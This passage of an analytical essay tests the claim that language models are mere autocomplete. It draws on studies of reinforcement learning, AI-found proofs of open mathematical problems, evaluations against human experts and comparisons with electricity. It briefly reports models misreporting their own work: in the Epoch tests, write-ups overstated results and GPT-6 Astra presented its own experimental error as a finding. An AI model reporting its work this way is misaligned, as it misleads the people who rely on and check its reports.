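A line of verse takes only a short plan, so this evidence doesn't show that the model could plan a company's move to a new office. Lindsey and his co-authors also reported that their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. But one clear case of planning is enough to refute the claim that a system trained to predict the next token can't plan at all.

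### What happens after a model learns to predict

Kelsey Piper's article in The Argument is mainly about post-training. When she repeated her question about the president in 1880 and asked for an answer in iambic pentameter, the GPT-2 base model treated the instruction as part of a document and continued with a story about a Mrs Taylor and some old letters. A current assistant wrote a poem that named Rutherford B. Hayes, though Claude later criticised the metre. Piper concluded that almost all the intelligent behaviour of these systems comes from the work developers do after building a next-token predictor.

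Piper's comparison shows well what post-training does to a chatbot's manners, but it can't establish where the intelligence comes from. GPT-2 not only lacks the later training of current assistants but is also much smaller than any of them, and Piper herself calls it a weak predictor. A larger base model can do much more. GPT-3, for example, answered many questions correctly when the prompt began with a few example questions and answers.

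The reader who objected that all these models still predict tokens also said that almost all the information in them is already in the base model. Piper had tried to answer the first point in advance by getting an assistant to write grammatical but very surprising text. She asked how a model could give an unlikely token if it could only give the likeliest one. The reader could easily answer that strange text is the likely continuation of a request for strange text. But on this reading, "it produces likely tokens" is compatible with anything a model might write, so the reader can't also use it to predict what a model will fail to do.

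Researchers have tested the reader's other point more directly. Yang Yue, Zhiqi Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared base models with versions that had received reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They let each model try a problem many times and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

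1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

The number of attempts matters. Suppose a base model solves an easy problem half the time and a hard one 2 per cent of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves the easy one 95 per cent of the time and never solves the hard one.

| | Average with 1 attempt | Average with 256 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 26% | Over 99% |
| After reinforcement learning | 47.5% | 50% |

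Yue and his co-authors found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, when each model had 128 attempts, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version. The researchers concluded that the training they studied had made the models more likely to use solutions they could already find, and had not taught them new ones.

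Other researchers disputed this. Xumeng Wen, Zihan Liu and colleagues (2025) argued that with enough attempts a base model often reaches the right number through faulty reasoning. When they counted an attempt only if its reasoning was also correct, the trained models kept their lead. In *ProRL*, Mingjie Liu, Shizhe Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a small reasoning model for much longer than usual, on a wider range of problems. It learned to solve some puzzles that the starting model had failed on every attempt.

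Lifan Yuan, Weize Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled experiment in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They invented functions that rearrange strings of letters, which no model could have seen in earlier training, and taught a model each function separately. Reinforcement learning on combinations of two functions then improved the model's performance on combinations of more than two, while the same training on single functions did not. The model seems to have learned how to combine functions it had already learned, though whether that counts as a new ability depends partly on how the term is defined.

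The disagreement therefore seems to depend on how long the training lasts, what it includes and how people count success. Yue and his co-authors probably described the training runs they studied correctly, but extending their conclusion to all reinforcement learning would be a mistake.

Neither side's results support the claim that a chatbot can't reason because it is autocomplete. If Yue and his co-authors are right, the base model, which is the part most like autocomplete, could already solve hard problems some of the time, and if their critics are right, later training can add abilities the base model lacked. The dispute matters more for Piper's claim about where the intelligent behaviour comes from, and her reader may be closer to the truth about that than she is.

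### Proofs that nobody had written

Open problems in mathematics are a good test of the idea that a model can only repeat what people have written, because nobody has published a solution for it to copy. By the end of 2026, AI systems had solved many of them.

In May a model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. OpenAI's *model disproves discrete geometry conjecture* describes the system as a general-purpose reasoning model that nobody had trained specifically for mathematics or aimed at this problem. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it.

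On 6 October OpenAI released results on hundreds more problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted 372, of which the models had fully solved 63 per cent and special cases of another 27 per cent. Only 21 per cent of the results were counterexamples, so most of the work was not a search for one case that breaks a rule. They estimated very roughly that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing.

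The release also shows how often the models failed. They produced a result on about 9 per cent of the about 4,000 problems OpenAI gave them, and a full solution on about 6 per cent. OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs within days and repaired 14 others. These figures help estimate whether a model will solve a particular problem, but they don't support the claim that it can never solve a new one.

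Later that month OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge had posed in 1991. Waves can focus sharply, but the conjecture holds that they can't stay that way for long, so at a typical moment the focusing is much milder than in the worst case. Three mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. The models proved it in every dimension, and with it two other famous conjectures, Kakeya's and Stein's. *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026) reports that the key step was a newly constructed auxiliary differential equation. The models finished the proof on 18 October, and the next day OpenAI had a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

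On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Aaronson (2026) gives a version for beginners in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. In this version, the number of primes up to *N* is close to what one would expect if each number *x* had a 1/ln *x* chance of being prime, with an error not much larger than the square root of *N*. Up to a million, this rule predicts about 78,630 primes and there are 78,498. The difference of about 130 is well below 1,000, the square root of a million.

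The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers confirmed it within a day. Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code, two programs confirmed that his theorem matched Mathlib's statement exactly, and several independent checkers accepted the proof.

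Aaronson had pointed out that bugs in Lean once allowed people to prove that 0 = 1. Two of the checkers address this worry because they come with a mathematical proof that they can't accept a false proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran separate checks on all 175,187 files, found no errors, and confirmed that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms.

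However, a Lean check covers only the code. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a study that compared the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The study found that the two versions did not correspond, so the Lean check could not show that the written argument was correct. This problem doesn't arise for the Riemann proof, because Alpöge published it only as code.

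Aaronson's title makes fun of the phrase "stochastic parrots", which is fair if the phrase means that a model can only repeat or rearrange what people have said. Claude still produced its share of the proof one token at a time, so the autocomplete description remains literally true. But someone relying on the keyboard comparison would have expected text that reads like a proof and contains a mistake. The Riemann proof is almost the opposite, because its logic is correct but the draft ran to 250,000 pages. *AI is turning math into a science* (Cutts, 2026) reports that Alpöge considered the draft unfit to publish.

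Lean probably helped a great deal. If errors compound as LeCun described, an argument this long should have almost no chance of being right. But a system that uses Lean can detect an invalid step and try another, so it doesn't have to get millions of lines right the first time.

### How much Alpöge contributed

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of language models, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but thought many people had misread it. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) stresses that Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician, guided Claude for months rather than just typing "Solve Riemann" and waiting. Marcus doubts that current AI could have found the proof without him.

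*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement by Alpöge that supports part of this. Alpöge writes that he had Claude work with him on combining two ideas from a simpler problem, and that he led them to the right setting for applying those ideas to the real one. After that, he says, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". For example, Claude suggested a length for a construction built from a long chain of steps, and Alpöge expected that length to astonish other mathematicians.

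Marcus's point therefore counts against the claim that an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis alone, but not against the claim that Claude contributed new mathematics. The second claim is enough to refute the idea that such systems only repeat existing text. Nobody has reported what happens when Claude works on the problem without Alpöge, so his help doesn't show that Claude needed it.

Other results involved much less guidance. OpenAI described the May disproof as autonomous, and Torres cites a *Quanta Magazine* report that most of the October results came from a single prompt. Some results required much more computing, though. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, at a cost of millions of dollars. Mathematicians also disputed whether OpenAI had picked up its research direction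 from Alpöge and his colleague Tristan Buckmaster.

Marcus is more convincing when he argues that these successes may not generalise far. Lean can check a proof exactly, and Mathlib contains over two million lines of mathematics that people spent years writing. Medicine and business have nothing comparable. He compares the result to Deep Blue's defeat of Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, which didn't lead to much outside chess. The comparison is partly weak because Deep Blue could only play chess, while OpenAI's May result came from a general-purpose model. But a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would still be poor evidence that the same system can draft a reliable contract.

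### Whether a proof has to be understood

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede object on different grounds in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that a proof should be something people can share and understand, and that it should give them insight. On this view, 17 million lines of code that nobody can follow are not a proof in the full sense. Cutts reports that the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg took a similar position a year earlier, saying of a hypothetical Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, "I just don't care that that exists."

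They have a point about what mathematicians want. Cutts estimates that just reading the code would take more than 13 working years. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Rubinstein has begun a guide for human readers, with help from three AI systems. The draft of 22 November is 265 pages long and still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove.

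Their objection affects the claim that AI has advanced our understanding of the prime numbers, which is so far only slightly true. It doesn't affect the claim that the Riemann hypothesis is true, or that Claude can help to find a valid argument for it. Someone who adopts their definition can say that Claude hasn't produced a "proof", but will need another word for the argument that convinced the checkers. The objection is also weaker for the May result, which mathematicians have explained in a paper of their own, and for the local smoothing conjecture, which OpenAI published with a written proof. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls such manuscripts "a form of raw research data" that people still have to turn into understanding.

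### A research task that models failed

AI systems did much worse when asked to improve the training of AI itself. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI reported asking two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. Despite experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models, which already knew of the human method, did better but still didn't fully solve the task.

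The models failed when the training method was new to them and improved when they had read about it, which is consistent with the autocomplete description. But novelty can't be the whole explanation, because the proofs were new too. The difference in feedback may matter more, since Lean definitively checks every step of a proof, while an experiment with a training method is slow and expensive, and its result can be due to chance. The autocomplete description fits both tasks equally well, so it would not have helped anyone predict which one the models would fail.

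| What "autocomplete" leads one to expect | What researchers found | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Better results when the right answer is common-looking text | GPT-4 decoded 51% of probable messages and 13% of improbable ones, and o1 decoded 92% and 47% | Right for models of 2023 and 2024, and worth testing in new ones |
| Falsehoods as fluent as truths | Base models have to guess at rare facts, but one later model declined 52% of questions | Right about the risk, wrong if it implies that developers can't reduce it |
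| Instructions continued, not followed | GPT-2 continued them, and current assistants follow them | Right for base models, wrong for assistants |
| No regard for later words | Claude 3.5 Haiku chose a rhyme before starting the line | Wrong |
| No new abilities from post-training | Yue and his co-authors found none, but other researchers found some | Disputed |
| Nothing that people haven't more or less written already | AI systems proved the local smoothing conjecture and, with Alpöge, the Riemann hypothesis | Wrong |
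| Failure at new research tasks | Two models achieved 15% and 2% of a human training method's gain | Right for this task, wrong for many open problems in mathematics |

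## Judging language models by comparison with people

Flattering descriptions of AI systems often compare them to people, as in "PhD-level" or "it passed the exam, so it can do the job". When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, reported that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki considered it the "Automated AI Research Intern" he had wanted. Someone who hears this will expect the system to do whatever a good intern can do, including many things nobody has tested.

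### From an exam to a job

A hospital that hires a doctor partly because she passed her exams assumes that she can do more than answer exam questions. To pass, she had to remember a great deal, read carefully and reason about unfamiliar cases, and she will use the same abilities on the ward. The hospital's inference relies on this prior association between exam results and good work in people. Exams leave out abilities that almost every human candidate has, such as remembering what a patient said an hour ago, so a pass is little evidence that a machine has them.

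How strongly an exam pass indicates ability depends on who is taking the exam. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the people who take an accountancy exam could do the job, and that 90 per cent of those who could do it pass, compared with 30 per cent of those who couldn't. The likelihood ratio is 90/30, or 3, so a pass raises the probability that a candidate can do the job from 0.5 to 0.75. Now suppose that language models have been trained on so many past papers that those that can't do the job pass as often as those that can. The ratio is then 1, so a pass is no evidence that a model can do the job.

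*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) explains that a test is valid only given background assumptions about the people or systems taking it. One of its examples is the false-belief test, in which a child must realise that a character will look for something where she left it, not where somebody has since moved it. In 2023 Michal Kosinski found that GPT-3 did about as well on such stories as nine-year-olds. Tomer Ullman then made small changes to the stories without changing the inference they required, and performance fell sharply. The model's training data may have included similar stories, whereas researchers have many other reasons to think that children can understand what someone else believes.

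Conversation can mislead people in the same way as an exam. Descartes thought that using words appropriately in all sorts of situations was the only reliable outward sign of thought. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) argues that language models disrupt this association in practice, because they write fluently whether or not they have the other abilities that fluent people have. Researchers can make similar assumptions. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (Ibrahim and Cheng, 2025) lists five human-centred assumptions that shape work on language models, including that researchers should evaluate the models on benchmarks meant for people.

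### What people infer from one answer

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studies how people generalise from a language model's answer to one question to how it will do on another. The researchers recruited participants online and used questions from 79 tasks, including law, chemistry and logic puzzles. Each participant estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, then saw its answer to a different question and could revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments.

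For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing one answer didn't change people's estimates about the other. When people did revise, they often reasoned as they might about a person or a calculator. One participant explained, "This question is just math, it should know". The researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to predict when people would revise their estimates. It predicted more revisions after wrong answers than after right ones, which suggests that people were more likely to generalise from failure than from success.

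Some of the inferences were reasonable but wrong. Llama-2 70B, a model from Meta, correctly worked out which position a footballer was playing after a series of swaps. People who saw this became more confident that it would correctly answer another question about swaps that had almost the same wording, but it got that one wrong.

One model can answer more questions correctly than another and still serve its user worse. The researchers imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the easier single-variable kind. A user who correctly sees the first model's limits will use it only for arithmetic and get only correct answers. If the same user assumes the second model can do all mathematics, and gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, a third of the answers will be wrong.

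To measure this problem in real models, Vafa and colleagues scored how well people's expectations matched what each model got right. If a person gives a model probability *b* of being right, the score is *b* when the model is right and *α*(1 − *b*) when it is wrong, where *α* is how much a mistake matters compared with a success. A person should use the model only when *b* is greater than *α*/(1 + *α*). This threshold is 50 per cent when mistakes and successes matter equally, and 99 per cent when a mistake matters 99 times as much. The table gives scores for four of the eight models, rescaled to between 0 and 1, where higher is better.

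| Model | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 99% threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models when mistakes counted no more than successes, and the worst at the 99 per cent threshold. The researchers concluded that larger models can give people false confidence when the stakes are high.

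But the gap at that threshold is small. Mistakes count so heavily there that the score almost entirely measures how much people doubted the answers that turned out to be wrong. A score of 0.38 or 0.39 means they gave those answers about a 60 per cent chance of being right, on average, and the best and worst models differ by only a point or two. This is weak evidence that better models mislead people more, but better evidence that GPT-4's greater ability did not help people foresee its mistakes. The researchers also used BERT to estimate people's expectations for this comparison, and they never told participants which model they were judging, so nobody could use what they knew about GPT-4.

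In a smaller experiment, participants judged answers from both people and language models without knowing which was which. When participants were confident that an answer would be right, it was right more often if it came from a person. This would be expected if people generalise more accurately about other people than about language models. However, the experiment covered only school chemistry and one kind of logic puzzle, and the human answers came from 15 people.

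### Whether models fail at what people find hard

An employer can give a new employee easy work without checking all of it, because people who can do hard tasks rarely fail at easy ones of the same kind. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested whether the same was true of 32 language models released between 2020 and 2023. The models added numbers, unscrambled anagrams, named the largest city near a given place, answered science questions and rearranged information. The researchers based each question's difficulty rating on people's estimates of how likely an average person was to get it wrong.

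The models made more mistakes on questions that people considered harder, but there was hardly any level of difficulty at which users could rely on a model to be right. One exception was GPT-4, which was almost perfect on science questions up to medium difficulty. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mostly on medium and hard questions, and none of Meta's LLaMA models reached 60 per cent accuracy even on the easiest ones.

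People who checked the answers often accepted wrong ones. They were reliable only on easy sums and many of the anagrams, which are simple to verify. Later models also more often gave plausible wrong answers where earlier ones had given no usable answer. A junior employee who can't do a task may say so or hand in obviously unfinished work, and the earlier models' unusable answers at least resembled unfinished work.

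These results are now out of date. Zhou and colleagues excluded models that used tools or sophisticated reasoning, as the best systems now do. In a follow-up document, they collected dozens of examples of similar problems in o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other 2024 models. Because the examples were hand-picked, they prove that the failures still happened, but not how often. At least one trend has since reversed in some models. OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini, for example, declined to answer about half the questions in the factual test described earlier.

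Models also made some of the same mistakes as people. People reason less well when logic conflicts with what they already believe. Many accept "All flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers" because the conclusion is true, although it doesn't follow. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024) reports that models tended to fail on the same logic problems as people, though the two differed more on a harder puzzle. Comparing models with people can therefore predict some errors well, especially for someone who knows how people go wrong.

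### Expert calculations and rejected work

By late 2026 the best systems could do some work that only a few specialists can do. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, with web search and the ability to write and run programs, got the right final answer to 49 of them at an average cost of under $3. The researchers had first marked several of its answers wrong, but then found errors in the experts' solutions.

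One of the problems concerns black holes in four-dimensional space-time. A physicist would find a paper on a similar case in five dimensions, adapt the equations and write a program to solve them. One of the paper's authors took about a day to solve it. Two weaker systems used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged, a mistake that Chandra and colleagues think a human expert would have noticed. One of these systems, GLM 5.3, solved only 21 of the 50 problems, so whether "AI" is good at physics depends a great deal on the model.

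"PhD-level" understates Astra's calculations, because no physicist has the expertise to attempt more than a fraction of these problems, but it is too generous if it suggests that Astra can do a physicist's whole job. Somebody had already chosen the problems and stated them precisely, and they mostly required known techniques. Chandra and colleagues say that current systems lack physicists' "taste" in problems and are not good at switching to a related but easier problem when the original is too hard. They acknowledge that they base this on their experience and conversations and have not measured it.

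Epoch AI, the research group that tested whether models could invent a training method, also gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Its staff judged the results by the standards they apply to each other. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. A human employee who handed in any of this work would have had to revise it or start again.

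In one task, Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but didn't let them write enough text, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. A physicist who could solve 49 of those 50 problems would be very unlikely to make this mistake without noticing.

Models that score 65 per cent may have met the easier requirements, so the score doesn't mean that they can do 65 per cent of the job. Hong and colleagues point out that someone still has to find and fix the mistakes. But Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, so the test makes the models look a little less useful than they are.

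Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models tested, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard for an employee. Epoch is one small organisation, and many jobs involve less judgement than its research does. But its results are a good reason not to assume that a model with the best test scores can take over somebody's work.

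The best model also varies from subject to subject. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives Astra a record score of 170 in mathematics on Epoch's scale, but 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 has 167. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra led overall on 206 professional tasks but was bad at software engineering. People have strengths and weaknesses too, so these differences alone don't make models unlike people. Astra's mistake with its own experiment is more surprising, because people who are that good at research calculations can usually tell when an experiment has gone wrong.

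*Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the business professor Ethan Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do almost any mental work that people can. The word "jagged" is a useful warning that the model is bad at some tasks, but it doesn't specify which ones.

### Expecting a very smart, very motivated person

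In her article for The Argument, Kelsey Piper writes that for almost all tasks that can be done on a computer, the best way to predict what Claude will do is to imagine "a very smart, very motivated human". She doesn't think Claude is the same kind of thing as a person, and she accepts that it lacks some aspects of human intelligence. Her claim is that this way of predicting works better than others, so the fair way to test it is to compare it with them.

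| Task | Expected of a phone keyboard | Expected of a very smart, motivated person | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 physics problems from many fields | Almost none right | Good answers in one or two fields | GPT-6 Astra solved 49 |
| A basic chart for Epoch | Nothing usable | An acceptable chart | Fable 5.1 usually made one |
| A small experiment for Epoch | Nothing usable | A sound experiment, or at least an honest account of what went wrong | Astra mistook its own error for a finding |
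| A test of everyday computer use | Complete failure | Success at nearly everything, given time | Astra scored 72.6% |

OpenAI tested Astra on OSWorld 2.0, a set of tasks that involve operating ordinary software. Astra took about 40 minutes per task. One of Piper's readers had objected that Claude couldn't really operate programs with windows and buttons, a weakness that has shrunk but hasn't gone away.

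Piper's rule does better than the keyboard comparison on every row, but her claim that it is better than "anything else" is too strong. The rule makes Astra look worse at physics than it is, and better at checking its own work. A more accurate comparison would be with a very smart person who has read almost everything, works quickly and sometimes misses obvious mistakes. No such person exists, so this comparison is mostly a list of things people have learned by testing the models.

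The list also needs regular updating. Mantell and Stewart report that within six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90 per cent of runs at its basic difficulty. A person's weaknesses rarely disappear that fast, so an impression of a colleague stays reliable for much longer than an impression of an AI system.

The reader who doubted that Claude could operate such programs also asked whether Piper would give it a credit card and let it book a trip. A very smart, very motivated person can still be a bad choice for this if they occasionally book the wrong month and report that everything went well. Whether to delegate a task depends on how often it goes right, how much harm mistakes do, and how easily someone can catch them.

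### Failures with an incidental cause

Comparing models with people can also make the models look less capable than they are. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe two ways this happens. One, which they call auxiliary oversight, is to assume that a system must lack an ability if it fails a test of it. People don't usually assume this about each other. If a nervous student fails an exam on material she knows, her teachers may well blame her nerves.

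Sometimes a test requires a skill besides the one it is meant to measure. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank tested whether models could tell "every child has studied" from "every child have studied". They asked models which sentence was better, and also checked which one the models gave the higher probability. Models often did better when judged by the probabilities, because a model can follow a rule of grammar in its predictions without being able to answer questions about the rule. Most people can do both, so the extra demand is easy to overlook.

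Unequal conditions can also distort a comparison. In one study, people did better than language models on sentences with several nested clauses, but only the people had received training and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the models' prompts, the models did at least as well as people. *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements* describes a similar reversal, in which people beat a range of models at understanding short puzzles only when the people could reread the text. It isn't obvious that preventing people from rereading is fairer, since a language model can use the whole text while it answers. The dispute matters less for newer models such as GPT-5, which got everything right.

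A model may also need more computation than the test allows. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing before it answers. It had to complete a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and then needed larger jars because something was too big. After a few repetitions it favoured "jars", which makes no sense, but after more it favoured "glow sticks". Anyone who had tested it with only a few repetitions might have concluded that it couldn't understand the sentence.

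What a model learned earlier can also interfere with a method it learns later. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to add numbers that wrap around, as hours do on a clock. The network developed a general method, but it had already memorised some answers, and these kept interfering with new sums until further training removed the memorised answers.

An enthusiast can explain away any failure in this way. Millière and Buckner say that such explanations need independent evidence, even when they are about people. The best way to get it is usually to remove the supposed obstacle and test again, as Lampinen did. If the model still fails, the explanation was probably wrong.

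People can also disagree about what is incidental. In one kind of puzzle, if ABC becomes ABE, then MNO should become MNQ. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell found that models did worse when the puzzle used a scrambled alphabet, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions, which the models did badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter. If they are right, the failure is poor evidence about whether the models can reason by analogy, though it is still good evidence about whether they can solve scrambled puzzles without tools.

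The same distinction matters at work. Noticing a badly chosen limit is part of a researcher's job, so the text limit was more than an incidental obstacle, even though Astra would probably have run a better experiment if someone had told it to allow more text. To point out the mistake, an employer would first have to find it by checking Astra's work.

### Aeroplanes, birds and submarines

The other error, which Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic chauvinism, is to dismiss a system's success because the system didn't achieve it the way a person would. Suppose a network learns a general method of addition that no person uses. It can add, because its method works for sums it has never seen. By contrast, the lookup table described earlier is a poor adder because it doesn't generalise.

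An aeroplane doesn't flap its wings, but nobody concludes that it only imitates flight. In 1984 the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked that asking whether machines can think is about as relevant as asking whether submarines can swim. English speakers say that aeroplanes fly but seldom say that submarines swim, and this wording doesn't affect how either machine performs. A navy that wants to cross an ocean underwater needs to know its submarine's range and speed.

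Dijkstra's remark is a good reply to someone who accepts that a system can do a task but insists that it isn't "really" doing it. But how a system works can still matter. A bird that can fly a long way can also land on a branch, while an airliner can carry hundreds of people across an ocean but needs a runway. Someone who had only seen birds might expect anything that flew so far to be able to land in a garden. The airliner's flight is as real as the bird's, but because it flies differently, it lacks other abilities that go with flight in birds.

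Astra's physics results can be read the same way. It solved 46 of the 50 problems even without web search, and Chandra and colleagues think that the leading models have memorised much of the research literature. Memorisation doesn't make the answers any less correct, so it gives a physicist who needs a calculation no reason to reject them. But a person who knew all those formulas by heart would have spent years among physicists, and would probably have learned from them which problems are worth solving. Astra didn't learn the formulas that way, so its knowledge of them is much weaker evidence that it could choose a good research project.

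## Judging AI by comparison with earlier technologies

Five comparisons between AI and earlier technologies come up often, and most lead to conclusions about how fast AI will spread, how people should use it, or whether anyone can control it.

| Comparison | Usual conclusion | What it concerns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Electricity | AI will take decades to transform the economy | Spread |
| Print, libraries and markets | AI will change who controls information and who profits from it | Use |
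| Calculators | People should give a chatbot text to work on, not ask it for facts | Use |
| Engines and horses | AI will push people out of paid work | Spread |
| Nuclear weapons | Governments should restrict who can have powerful AI | Control |

A listener can easily mistake a comparison with an earlier technology for evidence about what AI can do. Someone who hears that AI is like electricity, for example, may conclude that next year's models will be only slightly better than this year's.

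### Electricity and the rebuilding of factories

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are the best-known advocates of the comparison with electricity. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predict that AI will transform the economy "on the timescale of decades". They class AI with electricity and the internet as a normal technology, and reject treating it as a separate species or a superintelligence.

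In a steam-powered factory, one big engine turned a long shaft, and the machines stood in a line along it. Replacing the engine with one big electric motor brought little benefit. Roots of Progress' *big tech transitions are slow* explains that to gain more, owners had to give each machine its own motor and then rearrange the factory, which meant redesigning the building and the equipment. According to Axios' *There is no productivity crisis, experts say* (2018), the economist Chad Syverson found that at least half of American factories still had no electricity in 1919. In Krugman's *How Should We Think About the Economics of AI?*, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson says that companies began installing electric motors in the 1880s but saw no big productivity gains until 30 or 40 years later.

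Steam was also slow to raise productivity. An IMF article (2025) cites the historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that it had a noticeable effect in Britain only after 1830. Before then, the industries that used steam were too small a part of the economy to make much difference.

The delay therefore came mostly from the time people needed to reorganise their work, and much less from weak motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same delay with AI. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference divide the process into four stages: developers invent a method, they turn it into products, individuals start using the products, and people and organisations adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) gives air traffic control as an example of how long the last stage can take. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the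 drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious.

The guide also explains that this forecast doesn't depend on AI progress slowing down. After GPT-5 disappointed them in 2025, many readers became more sympathetic to Narayanan and Kapoor, who considered this a misunderstanding. They expect slow effects even if the models keep improving rapidly, so neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough is evidence for or against their view. Used this way, the comparison with electricity doesn't indicate whether a model can prove a theorem.

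Narayanan and Kapoor make some claims about capability. For instance, they predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections. They base this prediction on the idea that elections involve a lot of chance that no amount of computing can remove, not on a comparison with electric motors.

### Whether AI needs a new factory

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario "AI 2027", thinks AI won't face the delay that electricity did. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the group argues that an office doesn't have to be rebuilt around AI, because a lawyer can consult it as she would a paralegal. The group also thinks the most eager users matter most, and that AI companies, government staff and armed forces will adopt AI much faster than a cautious hospital.

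The two groups disagree even about how much people already use AI. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 per cent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. The figures differ this much mostly because they count different kinds of use.

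Narayanan and Kapoor warn against treating access as adoption. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but that use took up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. The AI Futures Project replies that hours are a poor measure of importance, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon.

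They also disagree about safety. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate when its maker, Epic, tested it, but it missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. They expect failures like this to keep adoption slow wherever mistakes could cause serious harm. The AI Futures Project considers such tools outdated. In the 2010s, a hospital had to buy and install each one, but a doctor can now put a treatment plan into a chatbot without asking anyone's permission.

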